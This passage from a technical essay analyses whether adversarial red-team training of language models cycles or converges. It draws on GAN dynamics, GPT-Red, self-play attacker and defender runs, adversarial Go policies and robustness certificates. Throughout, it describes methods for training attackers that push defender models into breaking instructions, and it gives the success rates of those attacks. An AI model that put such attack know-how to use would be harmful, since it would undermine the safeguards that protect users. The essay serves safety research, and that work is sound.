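A similar test exists for cycles. It uses a surface that cuts across the cycle. The return map takes a point on the surface near the cycle to the point where the path from it next crosses the surface in the same direction. The point where the cycle itself crosses is a fixed point of this map. The eigenvalues of the map's Jacobian there, called multipliers, show how much a disturbance grows or shrinks per lap. The cycle attracts if every multiplier has modulus below 1, and it is unstable if any has modulus above 1. For a cycle made of discrete steps, the multipliers are the eigenvalues of the product of the Jacobians of the successive updates, which is how the multipliers for the Leader game arise.

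With two variables in continuous time, a cycle has a single multiplier, which is the exponential of the area expansion rate integrated over a lap. In matching pennies, the replicator equations preserve areas in log-odds, so the multiplier is exactly 1 and the cycle is neutral. In the modified xy game, areas expand at the rate ε(1 − 3y²), which averages about −ε over the cycle. A lap takes about 2π units of time, so the multiplier is about e^(−2πε). For ε = 0.01 this is 0.94, and a disturbance takes about 11 laps to halve.

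Attraction this weak may be invisible in practice. With steps of 0.01 and gradient noise with a standard deviation of 1, the typical displacement from the cycle is about 0.7 by a linear estimate, more than half the cycle's radius. The cycle's width would appear to wander almost as if the cycle were neutrally stable. With a tenth of the noise, the displacement would be about 0.07, and the cycle would be easy to see.

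A developer can't write down the return map of a large training run but could estimate it. The developer would copy a checkpoint together with the optimiser's memory, alter one copy slightly, and train both copies on the same data with the same random numbers. Comparing the copies after a lap would show whether the difference between them had shrunk. It is better to compare their behaviour, such as refusal rates on a fixed set of attacks, than their weights, because many changes in the weights don't affect behaviour. Each trial tests only one direction, so the developer would need to try several disturbances and follow them for several laps.

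The experiment works only if the unaltered copy returns close to its starting behaviour. If the attacker has learned new attacks in the meantime and the defender has changed to counter them, there is no closed cycle to test.

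## What has been observed in real training loops

The best-known red-team experiments on language models show no clear cycle, but they were not designed to look for one. The one recent experiment that counted rings of strategies used a programming game, not a safety task. Most of the other evidence is indirect and consists of success rates during training, measures of attack variety, and a few tests of old models against newer ones.

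### How to recognise a cycle

In a cycling run, old strategies come back in the same order each time, and checkpoints beat one another in a ring. If every model plays the same role, three checkpoints are enough, as in rock-paper-scissors. If attackers and defenders are separate, attackers cannot play one another, so the shortest ring has four members. The old attack beats the old defence, which stops the new attack, which beats the new defence, which stops the old attack.

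Neutral cycles also have both these features. To show that a cycle is attracting, a developer has to disturb the run and see whether it returns to the same cycle.

In matching pennies, on the loop where both probabilities swing between 0.2 and 0.8, the attacker's success rate against the current defender moves only between 40 and 60 percent, rising and falling twice per lap. Testing attackers against a saved defender shows the cycle more clearly. Suppose the developer saves the defender when it screens email 80 percent of the time. The attacker from a quarter of a lap earlier succeeds against it 32 percent of the time, the attacker from the same moment 50 percent, and the attacker from a quarter of a lap later 68 percent. For attackers from the half lap after that, the success rate falls back to 32 percent.

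A success rate that rises and falls during training is therefore weak evidence of a cycle. It would also rise and fall if the attacker kept finding new weaknesses and the defender fixed each one for good. The table compares a cycle with other patterns that can look like one.

| Pattern | Later attackers against an old defender | Old attacks against later defenders | Do old tactics return? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
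| Cycle | Succeed more, then less, then more | Fail, then work again | Yes, in the same order |
| Steady improvement | Succeed more and more | Keep failing | No |
| Forgetting | May lose attacks that used to work | Work again | Only if the attacker rediscovers them |
| Collapse to one strategy | Change little | May work again if the defender stops practising | No, one tactic stays throughout |

Forgetting is the hardest of these to tell apart from a cycle. A language model can in principle resist both old and new attacks, unlike the defender in matching pennies, so it becomes vulnerable to an old attack again mainly by forgetting the defence. This is a cycle only if the attacker then returns to the old attack, the defender relearns the defence, and the sequence repeats.

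In *Governing Strategic Dynamics*, Shi, Xie and Li (2025) review similar problems in coevolution, where populations of programs evolve against each other. One is detachment, in which one side gets so far ahead that the other no longer receives a useful signal and drifts. On a graph of success rates, detachment can look like convergence. They also warn that a cycle can make a strong strategy look weak if it is tested at a bad moment. To address these problems, they score each candidate partly against a reference opponent that rarely changes. In three-move rock-paper-scissors, a plain evolutionary method ended farther from the equilibrium than it started, while the version with a reference opponent ended much closer.

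A run can also improve while cycling, if the attacker returns to each old tactic with more skill. Its success against an earlier version of the defender would then rise and fall around an upward trend, and a few widely spaced checkpoints might show only the trend.

### Generative adversarial networks

The first measurements on real networks came from generative adversarial networks. *The Numerics of GANs* (2017) traces failures of simultaneous gradient training to two kinds of eigenvalue at the fixed point: those with zero real part and those with a large imaginary part. The second kind causes trouble because of the step size. If an eigenvalue in continuous time is −a ± ib, with a positive, then a training step of size η turns it into 1 − ηa ± iηb. The modulus is below 1 only if

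η < 2a/(a² + b²)

With a = 0.1, the limit on the step size is 20 if there is no rotation, about 0.2 if b = 1, and about 0.002 if b = 10. Fast rotation can therefore prevent training from converging to a point that would attract it in continuous time.

*Complex Momentum for Optimization in Games* (2021) tracked the eigenvalues while a small network learned to generate points in eight clusters around a circle. When progress stopped, some eigenvalues were purely imaginary and others were real, so the players' updates rotated in some directions of weight space but not in others. The eigenvalues also grew and their angles spread out during training, so a stability test early in training may not describe the end of it.

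*A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) examined larger networks on several datasets. It drew a straight line through weight space from the start of training to the best solution and measured the angle between that line and the direction training would move. Training rotated near the solutions but settled at locally stable points instead of cycling indefinitely. Those points were not Nash equilibria, because each was a saddle point of the generator's loss, so the generator could have lowered its loss by changing its weights while the discriminator's stayed fixed. These results therefore give little support to defining equilibrium as either a stable cycle or a fixed point.

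Practitioners dealt with the instability by penalising the discriminator's gradients, limiting how sharply its output could change, and averaging the generator's weights over recent steps. Most image generation has since moved to diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images and are trained without an opponent. That move removed much of the practical reason to find out whether large adversarial networks cycle.

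### Digital Red Queen

Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) counted rings in *Digital Red Queen*. They used Core War, a 1984 game in which small programs called warriors share one computer's memory and try to make each other crash. In each round, a language model writes new warriors and modifies existing ones. A search procedure sorts them by how many processes they start and how much memory they cover, and keeps the best of each type so that the search does not narrow too soon. The best warrior becomes the round's champion, and the next round's goal is a warrior that beats the earlier champions, which never change.

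Their baseline has only one round. For each of 294 human-written warriors, they searched for a program that beats it. Together, the resulting specialists beat or tied 96.3 percent of the human warriors, but the average specialist beat or tied only 27.9 percent. (The paper's introduction says a single warrior "defeats" about 28 percent, but this figure includes ties.) Such narrow specialists could easily form rings, since beating one opponent is weak evidence of being able to beat another.

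In their main experiment, Kumar and colleagues ran many rounds from each of 96 starting warriors. They varied how many past champions each new warrior had to face, from only the latest to as many as ten. They counted rings of three among the champions, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. There were 77 percent fewer rings with the longest history than with the shortest.

That drop follows largely from the training objective. When each champion trains only against the one before it, the second beats the first and the third beats the second, if training succeeds. The three form a ring exactly when the first beats the third, so each such ring is one failure to keep an older skill. With the longer history, the third champion also trains against the first, and a ring appears only if this training fails. The count therefore shows that practice against old opponents prevents forgetting,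 but it doesn't show that shorter histories make training repeat in a loop.

The paper does not give the totals, so the percentage is also hard to judge. If a coin toss decided every match, a quarter of all triples would still form rings.

The champions' behaviour gives better evidence about cycling. Kumar and colleagues describe each champion's behaviour by its scores against 317 human-written warriors. The average share that a champion beat or tied rose over the rounds at every history length, even when each new warrior faced only the latest champion. Behaviour also changed less between rounds as a run went on. Part of that slowdown is automatic, because each new champion is a smaller part of a growing history. A cycle with ever longer laps, like the one in Shapley's game, would also produce a slowdown.

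A cycle is harder to reconcile with the comparison between runs. Over the rounds, the 96 runs became more alike in behaviour, while their code stayed as varied as before. Runs on the same cycle would normally be at different points on it, so their behaviour would stay varied. Instead, the runs seem to drift towards one general-purpose way of playing, though only weakly. Kumar and colleagues could detect the drift only by combining many runs, and their fitted curve implies that full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds.

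All the warriors play the same role, so the setup is closer to one-population rock-paper-scissors than to an attacker and a defender. The language model also does not learn during the run. It proposes changes to programs, and selection determines which programs are kept.

### GPT-Red

GPT-Red trains one attacker and many defenders at the same time. Wallace and colleagues call the training "healthy and stable", based on controlled runs in which the attacker tries to make a smaller defender break a higher-priority instruction. The two sides' rewards are usually not exact opposites across the whole system, but they often are for direct attacks like these.

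The attacker's success rate dips repeatedly during training. Wallace and colleagues attribute the dips to the defender learning to block a strategy, after which the attacker moves on to a new one. That would be steady improvement, but the curve would look similar if the attacker were returning to old strategies.

Two other observations suggest improvement. Simple attacks appear early in training and some more complex ones only later, so the attacker is at least not confined to a fixed set of tactics. Wallace and colleagues also tested saved attackers against saved defenders, and later attackers were nearly always better than earlier ones at breaking every defender, old or new.

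Matching pennies could not produce that result over a full lap, because an attacker that gets better against defenders that mostly screen email gets worse against those that mostly screen web pages. The result could appear in a run of less than half a lap, when all the saved defenders favor the same channel. But in matching pennies the success rate dips twice per lap, so a run with several dips would have completed at least one lap. If the dips and the checkpoint test describe similar runs, a simple cycle is unlikely to explain both. A small cycle among a few tactics is still possible, because averaging over many tasks could hide it.

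Wallace and colleagues use the checkpoint test only as evidence about the attacker. The same data could show whether later defenders have forgotten how to resist early attackers. The defender's resistance to held-out attacks rose roughly steadily, but those attacks do not necessarily include the ones it had learned to block earlier in the run. The paper reports no test of whether old strategies return and no experiment in which the researchers disturbed a run.

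In preliminary runs with a single defender, the attacker often failed in a different way, by collapsing onto a narrow class of strategies. Training against several defenders with different weaknesses rewards the attacker for probing each one and adapting. In a test against nine frozen defenders, attacks that worked on one did not always work on the other eight.

Adding defenders can prevent a collapse but still leave a cycle. Suppose several defenders play matching pennies against one attacker that cannot tell them apart, and all of them follow the replicator equations. Every defender's log-odds change at the same rate, 4y − 2, so the gaps between their log-odds stay constant and their strategies rise and fall together. The attacker responds to their average, and the strategies still return to where they started. If the attacker can tell the defenders apart, it plays a separate game against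 each, and each game has its own cycles.

A slower contest also takes place between generations of models. OpenAI has used attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors to train each of its main models since GPT-5.2. When Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-Red against successive models from GPT-5.3 onwards, its success rate fell steadily, to below 4 percent for GPT-5.6. This shows improvement against only one attacker, whose output GPT-5.6 had trained on. To find a cycle, OpenAI would also have to run the older attackers against the newer models.

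### Variety of attacks in self-play

Liu and colleagues, who train one model as both attacker and defender, sorted attacks into 35 tactics to compare how varied they were in self-play and in training against a fixed defender. The attacker that faced a fixed defender used a single tactic 86.3 percent of the time. In self-play, no tactic made up more than 30 percent of attacks.

Game theory predicts the collapse against a fixed defender, since a fixed strategy always has a best response that uses only one option. Relying on one tactic hurts the attacker only when the defender can react to it. But a defender that adapts does not guarantee varied attacks. When Liu and colleagues removed the private reasoning that each role writes before it acts, self-play produced the least varied attacks of all.

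Liu and colleagues also measured the variety of the attacker's tactics throughout training, and it stayed high in full self-play. The attacker was therefore using many tactics at each stage, not one after another. This counts against a cycle like Shapley's, in which each player uses almost only one option at a time. It does not rule out smaller swings, in which all the tactics stay in use but take turns being more common. The share of each tactic at each training step would show such swings, but they report only overall measures of variety over time.

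In Liu and colleagues' training curves, the defender starts badly and improves steadily while the attacker's success declines. Each curve is an average over three runs, which could hide a cycle, because three equal oscillations spaced a third of a cycle apart would cancel out almost completely. They did not test for cycling, and because they used one network in both roles, their results would in any case be weak evidence about two separate learners.

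### Training in turns

Wen and colleagues trained two separate models in turns. Like Wallace and colleagues, they tested attackers from different stages of training against defenders from different stages, using 320 prompts from a standard benchmark. The attacker improved at first, but the defender then adapted quickly, and further progress became increasingly difficult for the attacker. Wen and colleagues conclude that the game gradually stabilises and reaches an equilibrium.

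The test supports the first half of that conclusion better than the second. A success rate that levels off shows that this attacker has stopped making progress, which would also happen under detachment. At an equilibrium, no other attacker could do better either. Five automated attack methods not used in training still succeeded against one of the trained defenders between 11 and 55 percent of the time. Those tests used a different judge, so the figures are not directly comparable with the training rewards, but they suggest that the defender still had weaknesses. Wen and colleagues did not look for rings or returning strategies, although their checkpoint test contains much of the data needed to do so.

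*Learning to Attack and Defend* also alternates between training the attacker and the defender, switching every 10 steps. In the run it presents, the attacker starts with high rewards because it was trained beforehand. The defender catches up, and both sides' rewards then fluctuate until they settle after about 500 steps.

Training the agents in turns automatically causes some fluctuation. The attacker's success tends to rise while the attacker trains and fall while the defender trains, even if both improve steadily in the long run. If each phase lasts 10 steps, this produces a ripple that repeats every 20 steps, and only slower swings could be evidence of a cycle in the game itself.

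Phase length need not matter much for stability. In the xy game, N steps of size η against a frozen opponent have the same effect as one step of size Nη, because the gradient depends only on the opponent's position. As long as Nη is below 2, the path stays on a closed ellipse, and longer phases only stretch it. In matching pennies, if each phase lasts until the learner reaches a full best response, play jumps from corner to corner, the widest cycle possible.

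*Learning to Attack and Defend* compares phases of 10 steps with phases of one step, using three runs of each. With the longer phases, the attack success rate was the same or slightly lower on all four safety benchmarks, but the differences were within the spread between runs. All of these runs stopped after 300 steps. If their rewards were still fluctuating then, as in the longer run, part of the spread may come from stopping the runs at different points in the fluctuation.

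The settled rewards may not reflect an equilibrium either, because the attacker's tactics narrowed during training. Two methods meant to keep a model's word choices varied did not restore the variety of tactics. The defender remained weak against attacks unlike those it had trained on, and about 24 percent of attacks on one benchmark still succeeded. The paper suggests that the narrow attacks in training may be the reason. It also describes detachment, which occurred when the attacker had no training beforehand. The defender then dominated, because blocking weak attacks is easier than finding new ones. The paper does not test for cycling.

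Researchers disagree about whether training two models in turns is more stable than training them at once. Paulus and colleagues train both at once, partly because they expect alternation to cause instability. In the xy game, however, simultaneous steps spiral outward and alternating steps do not. Paulus and colleagues found one common reinforcement-learning method unstable in their setup, while *Learning to Attack and Defend* reports stable training with the same method. The two systems differ in too many other ways to tell whether the training schedule explains the different results, and "unstable" could mean divergence, collapse or circling.

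### Replaying past failures

If the defender is likely to forget, one remedy is to keep showing it old attacks. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this with one model that plays both attacker and defender for exactly opposed rewards. The system stores the prompts the defender failed to resist and the goals the attacker failed to find a working prompt for. It replays these cases during training, giving priority to those with low rewards and few earlier replays, and deletes a case once the model handles it well enough.

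Replaying stored failures during training reduced the success rates of six kinds of outside attack on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen defender from 4.3–5.8 percent to 1.3–3.0 percent. Wang and colleagues introduced replay partly to prevent forgetting, but this comparison does not show that forgetting was the problem. Replay also gives the model extra practice on difficult cases, which could help even a model that forgets nothing. A fairer comparison would replace the stored failures with an equal number of new, equally hard ones.

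Wang and colleagues could have used the stored cases to test for cycling, but did not. If the system kept a record of deleted cases, it could periodically check whether the defender still handles them. If the defender fails on a deleted case again, that is evidence of forgetting. If the attacker also returns to the same groups of cases in the same order, that is evidence of a cycle.

Replay may even widen a cycle. Suppose the defender in matching pennies trains half on the current attacker and half on a fading record of past attackers. Let u and v be the distances of x and y from one half, and let w be the average of v over the record, which fades over a time τ. Close to the even mixture, the replicator equations become

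u′ = ½v + ½w

v′ = −u

w′ = (v − w)/τ

Without the record, u and v would circle at a constant distance. With it, one pair of eigenvalues has a positive real part for every τ, so play spirals outward. For τ = 10, each lap is about 50 percent wider than the last. The defender is reacting partly to attacks the attacker has already abandoned, so it overcorrects.

This does not conflict with the Core War results, because the search there finds a new best program against the past champions in each round, whereas a gradient-trained defender takes small steps from its current parameters. Replay also need not harm language models. If a defender can resist old and new attacks at once, replay preserves what it has learned. The risk arises when resisting one attack makes another easier, as when a stricter policy on ambiguous requests leads the defender to refuse harmless ones.

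## What a cycle guarantees about the model that is released

Training may keep cycling, but a developer usually releases one checkpoint, which then stays fixed while attackers adapt to it. The theorem about averages applies to the whole cycle, and a single checkpoint can be far from the average.

### Where on the loop training stops

If training in the email and web page game follows the loop where both probabilities swing between 0.1 and 0.9, the defender's average mixture over a lap loses nothing. But a defender released at x = 0.9 loses 0.8 per round to an attacker who learns its mixture and always uses web pages.

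The size of the loop sets the worst case. The defender is most lopsided when y = ½, where x(1 − x) = 4V, so the highest exploitability on the loop is

m = √(1 − 16V)

The expected exploitability at a random stopping time also has an exact formula. Under the replicator equations, a lap takes time 4K(m), where K is the complete elliptic integral of the first kind, and exploitability averages artanh(m)/K(m) over the lap.

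| Defender's swing | Worst exploitability | Average over the lap | Share of the lap with exploitability below 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 33% |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 10% |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 6% |
| 0.01 to 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 3% |

Training scores don't help the developer choose a good checkpoint to release. On the 0.1 to 0.9 loop, the defender breaks even against its current attacker both at x = 0.9, y = 0.5, where its exploitability is 0.8, and at x = 0.5, y = 0.9, where its exploitability is zero. Its best training score, +0.4, comes when both probabilities are about 0.82 (or both 0.18), where its exploitability is 0.63. A developer who releases the checkpoint with the best training score does worse than one who stops at random.

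It does help to freeze several checkpoints, train a new attacker against each, and release the one that holds up best. On this loop, that would lead to the even mixture, because x passes through ½ twice per lap. When players have more options, a cycle can go around the equilibrium without ever reaching it. If two players learn ordinary rock-paper-scissors and both start at 50 percent rock, 25 percent paper and 25 percent scissors, the product of the three shares stays constant and each player's exploitability stays between 0.13 and 0.27, so no checkpoint from that run is safe.

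### A linear classifier that never settles

In adversarial training of classifiers, an attacker alters each input slightly to cause mistakes, the classifier trains on the altered inputs, and the two steps repeat. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2022) analyses a version simple enough to solve exactly, in which training does cycle and every point on the cycle can be bad.

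Each input belongs to class +1 or −1 and has many features, which are independent once the class is known. Feature i averages μᵢ in class +1 and −μᵢ in class −1. The classifier multiplies each feature by a weight and predicts the sign of the sum. It minimises a loss that penalises wrong and barely correct predictions, plus a penalty on large weights. The attacker maximises the same quantity and can shift every feature by up to ε. A feature is non-robust if |μᵢ| is at most ε, since a full shift can then cancel or reverse its correlation with the class.

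Take a feature with μ = 0.01 and let ε be 0.02, as in one of their experiments.

1. The classifier gives the feature a positive weight. The attacker shifts it down by 0.02 in class +1, where its average becomes −0.01.
2. The classifier retrains and gives it a negative weight. The attacker now shifts it up by 0.02, and its average becomes 0.03.
3. The classifier retrains and gives it a positive weight again.

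Balcan and colleagues prove that a nonzero weight on a non-robust feature either changes sign or becomes zero in the next round. The weights never converge if there are enough such features, the attacker's budget is large enough and the penalty on large weights is strong enough.

At the Nash equilibrium, the attacker shifts the feature down by only 0.01 in class +1 and up by 0.01 in class −1. The feature's average is then zero in both classes, so it carries no information and the classifier gives it no weight. The attacker then gains nothing from any other shift. Every equilibrium of the game has this same classifier. Alternating training doesn't reach equilibrium because the best attack on any non-zero weight is a full-sized shift. Averaging over the cycle doesn't recover the equilibrium either, because the shifts of −0.02 and +0.02 cancel and leave the feature at 0.01, as informative as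 before the attack. The guarantee for averages doesn't apply here because fully best-responding to the latest opponent is not a no-regret rule.

In the experiment, about 2,000 features were non-robust and one robust feature matched the class 70 percent of the time. Alternating training produced a classifier with perfect accuracy on unaltered inputs but zero robust accuracy, meaning it could not guarantee the right answer under attack for any test input. Putting the formula for the worst attack directly into the classifier's loss and minimising that instead gave 70 percent on both measures. On images of handwritten zeros and ones, the direct method reached about 80 percent robust accuracy by the tenth round, against about 20 percent for alternating training.

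Alternating training did about as well as the direct method when the classifier took only one gradient step per round. Robust accuracy was about 10 percentage points lower with two steps than with one, and almost 20 points lower with three. So accuracy fell because the classifier responded too fully to the latest attack, and a developer can avoid that. The direct method is harder to apply to deep networks, because there is no formula for the worst attack on them.

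For choosing which model to release, the fixed point is a better target than a stable cycle, even though alternating training doesn't reach it. The classifier at the fixed point has 70 percent robust accuracy. Accepting stable cycles as equilibria could describe these training runs correctly, but it would also count a classifier with no robust accuracy as a solution.

Follow-up papers disagree about how much of this applies to deep networks. *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (2023) connects it to robust overfitting, in which a network's robustness to new inputs declines late in training. The paper attributes this decline to the network memorising non-robust features after the learning rate drops, which resembles the linear classifier's mistake. In *AT-Field*, Xu, Li and colleagues object that the features of a deep network are not independent. They instead treat training examples as the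 players, and argue that two examples with similar features but different labels can make gradient descent cycle if they fall in different batches.

That argument is weaker than the linear result. All the batches train one network, so a fixed set of examples has a single total loss, and small enough gradient steps reduce it. Their own measurements on a standard image dataset show little sign of large swings. Under the strongest attack, the scores of each run's best and last checkpoints differ by at most 0.6 percentage points for all ten training methods, and are identical for seven of them.

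Alternating updates can also converge in some games. *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens* (2025) trains a classifier of harmful prompts against a generator of difficult examples, with a penalty for moving away from a reference model. It proves that, for a suitable penalty, the alternating updates approach a Nash equilibrium at a linear rate. The proof assumes that each player chooses a probability distribution directly, so it does not account for how network weights complicate training.

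### Go programs after three defences

Go is a favourable case for a defender because the game is exactly zero-sum, the attacker can only make legal moves, and the best programs play far better than any human. Even so, an adversary trained against a frozen copy of KataGo, the strongest open-source program, won 97 percent of its games. It gets KataGo to build a ring-shaped group of stones, then captures it. Researchers call this a cyclic attack because of the ring, not because training cycles. The adversary is otherwise so weak that amateurs beat it. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that the attack can work even when KataGo runs ten million search steps per move, and that one of the researchers learned to do it by hand.

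Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. KataGo's developer had already introduced the first, which was to start a small share of training games from hand-written positions containing rings. For the second, the researchers ran nine rounds of attack and defence training. For the third, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from the architecture. They then trained new adversaries against a frozen copy of each defended system.

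| Defence | Adversary | Defender's search steps per move | Adversary's win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| Hand-written positions, end of 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-written positions, end of 2023 | New attack without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-written positions, May 2024 | Retrained attack with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
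| Nine rounds of training | Adversary from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | Separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The nine-round experiment did not cycle. With a modest amount of search, each defender usually beat every adversary from earlier rounds, and adversaries beat the earlier defenders. Yet the final defender lost most of its games at 512 search steps to an adversary trained with less than 5 percent as much computing power. A defender's record against the opponents it met in training is therefore poor evidence of how it will do against new ones, even if training improves steadily and never returns to old strategies.

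The defences did increase the computing power needed for attacks, and the separately trained adversary rarely won once the defender searched more deeply. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack took little computing power. In their loop, finding attacks took 18 times as much as defending against them, which limited how many the defender could practise on.

The later evidence is anecdotal. In August 2026 the former world champion Ke Jie claimed on a livestream that people can still beat the best programs by playing chaotic, foolish-looking moves, even after giving the program a nine-stone head start. The Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), describes the method only loosely and gives no test results.

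### How well new attackers measure the worst loss

Training one new attacker gives a lower bound on exploitability that can be very loose. In *No Convergence in Learned Eavesdropping-Detection Dynamics for BB84 Quantum Key Distribution*, Bagunu (2026) trained a simulated eavesdropper and a detector in turn for up to 20 rounds. The eavesdropper intercepts part of a quantum transmission, which raises the transmission's error rate, and the detector chooses the error rate at which to abort. After each round, Bagunu trained a new eavesdropper against the frozen detector. With a moderately noisy channel, the share of eavesdroppers caught kept swinging from round to round, with a standard deviation of about 24 percentage points in both halves of the run.

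A control experiment suggests that much of this apparent cycle was variation between random seeds. Bagunu trained five eavesdroppers against the same unchanged detector, varying only the random seed, and repeated this for five detectors. For each detector, the standard deviation of the detection rates was between 8 and 39 points, as large as many of the swings during training. Good and bad rounds did tend to alternate at moderate noise, but too irregularly for a repeating cycle.

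One of those five detectors caught its eavesdroppers only 23 percent of the time on average, but the spread was so wide that it must have caught at least one of them most of the time. An evaluator who trained only that eavesdropper would have approved a poor detector. Bagunu concludes that evaluators cannot certify a detector from its performance in a single round. If a detector held against every possible attacker, its training history would not matter. But this is hard to verify in practice, so an evaluator should train several attackers and report the result for the most successful one.

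The attackers used to test a defender should also differ in method. Paulus and colleagues tested a defender based on the Qwen language model against the attacker it had trained against, which succeeded 11.3 percent of the time. Two outside methods that write readable prompts succeeded slightly less often, at 7.2 and 10.0 percent. A third, which uses the defender's gradients to search for text that works, succeeded 25.3 percent of the time. Without training, the same model had failed between 45 and 62 percent of the time, so the training helped a great deal. But testing with only the attacker from training would have shown less than half of the worst known failure rate.

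### Releasing something other than one checkpoint

A supporter of cycles can reply that all this counts only against freezing a checkpoint, which developers don't have to do. Tseng and colleagues themselves suggest defences that update while attackers are still searching for a weakness, and training methods that keep a population of strategies.

Continual updating works well if the defender learns from the attacks it faces. Suppose the defender at x = 0.9 keeps using multiplicative weights with a step size of 0.01, and an attacker who always knows its current mixture picks the less protected channel every round. The defender reaches the even mixture in about 110 rounds. Over 1,000 rounds it loses about 56 points, while the frozen defender loses 800. Knowing the current mixture doesn't help the attacker for long, because each attack leads the defender to protect that channel more.

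The result is different if the updates come from a private training loop that does not respond to what outside attackers do, because the released defender then follows the 0.1 to 0.9 loop on a schedule. An attacker who can track it gains 0.55 per round, or about 550 points over 1,000 rounds. If the attacker's information is a quarter of a lap old, the gain is zero, and if it is half a lap old, the attacker loses 0.55 per round. Such a schedule protects the defender only while it changes faster than attackers can follow. A defender that learns from real attacks has to notice them first, but a successful theft of private data may leave no sign, and a later update cannot undo it.

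Drawing a checkpoint at random from the full cycle gives the even mixture, which has zero exploitability, provided the attacker can't tell which checkpoint it faces. Suppose the population has two members, at x = 0.9 and x = 0.1, and the developer assigns one to each user for a whole session. Before the session starts, the attacker's expected gain is zero. After seeing the defender screen email once, the attacker can be 90 percent sure it faces the first member, and attacking through web pages then gains it 0.64 per round on average. To prevent this, the developer would have to draw a new checkpoint for every task and stop the attacker from probing within a task.

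*DiffFP* (2025) also notes that adding members to a population brings diminishing returns, and that a limited training budget fills it with under-trained strategies. *PoolFlip* (2025) trains a single network defender against a growing pool of attackers. It gives more weight to the attackers that are hardest for the current defender, which pushes training towards a good worst case instead of a good average, but only against attackers in the pool.

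An evaluator can also use a known cycle to choose which old attacks to try again. For a defender at x = 0.9, the most damaging attacker on the loop uses email only 10 percent of the time and appeared three quarters of a lap earlier. It gains 0.64 per round, compared with 0.8 for the best possible attacker. On the smaller loop between 0.4 and 0.6, the most damaging saved attacker gains only 0.04, while the best possible one gains 0.2. Testing against saved attackers shows a fraction m of the true exploitability, so it is least informative when the cycle is small. Old attacks are a quick first test, but the evaluator still has to train new ones.

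### What a certificate for a cycle would have to bound

Let D be a set that contains every defender on the cycle and every defender that disturbances are likely to produce. Let L(d, a) be what defender d loses to attack strategy a, beyond the value of the game. A certificate would state a number B such that

L(d, a) ≤ B for every d in D and every a that an attacker could use.

The guarantee has to hold for every defender in D because the developer might release any of them. A bound on the average over the cycle is enough only if the developer releases that average. The guarantee also has to cover attack strategies that never appeared in training. If the attacker had a third channel that the defender could not screen, every checkpoint and the even mixture of checkpoints would lose 1 per round to it. The average over a cycle that never used the third channel would not show this loss.

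The developer also needs evidence that training stays in D. This evidence is easier to get for an attracting cycle than for a neutral one, because noise can widen a neutral cycle until no bound below 1 holds. But an attracting cycle and a neutral cycle of the same width are equally exploitable.

An evaluator can't test every point of the cycle, but nearby defenders have similar losses. In matching pennies, if two defenders' probabilities of screening email differ by d, their exploitabilities differ by at most 2d. If the tested checkpoints are no more than 0.05 apart, every defender between them is within 0.025 of a tested one, so adding 0.05 to the worst exact result gives an upper bound for the whole cycle. For language models, the same step requires a bound on how much the answer probabilities of neighboring models differ on every possible prompt. Tests on a sample of prompts can't establish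 that bound, and attackers trained against each checkpoint give only lower bounds on L.

The loss in the certificate must measure the harm the developer cares about. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) shows that the usual practice of training on a smooth substitute for the error rate removes all guarantees about robustness. An attack that maximises the substitute need not cause a mistake, even when another attack would. The same problem affects certificates for fixed points, including the red-team equilibria that guarantee safety only according to a reward model.

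On the loop between 0.1 and 0.9, the best possible certificate is B = 0.8, compared with an exploitability of 1 for a defender that always screens email. A developer who can shrink the cycle gets a better bound. *Controlled-Minimax* (2026) does this with feedback from control theory in a very small generator and discriminator game. Its training spirals in to the equilibrium, while the standard method stays on a limit cycle. A developer who can measure the worst loss at every point of a cycle can release the best point, and then needs only an ordinary certificate for one fixed model. A certificate for the whole cycle is worth the extra work mainly when training continues after release and users always get the latest checkpoint, because a single bound then covers every future version.
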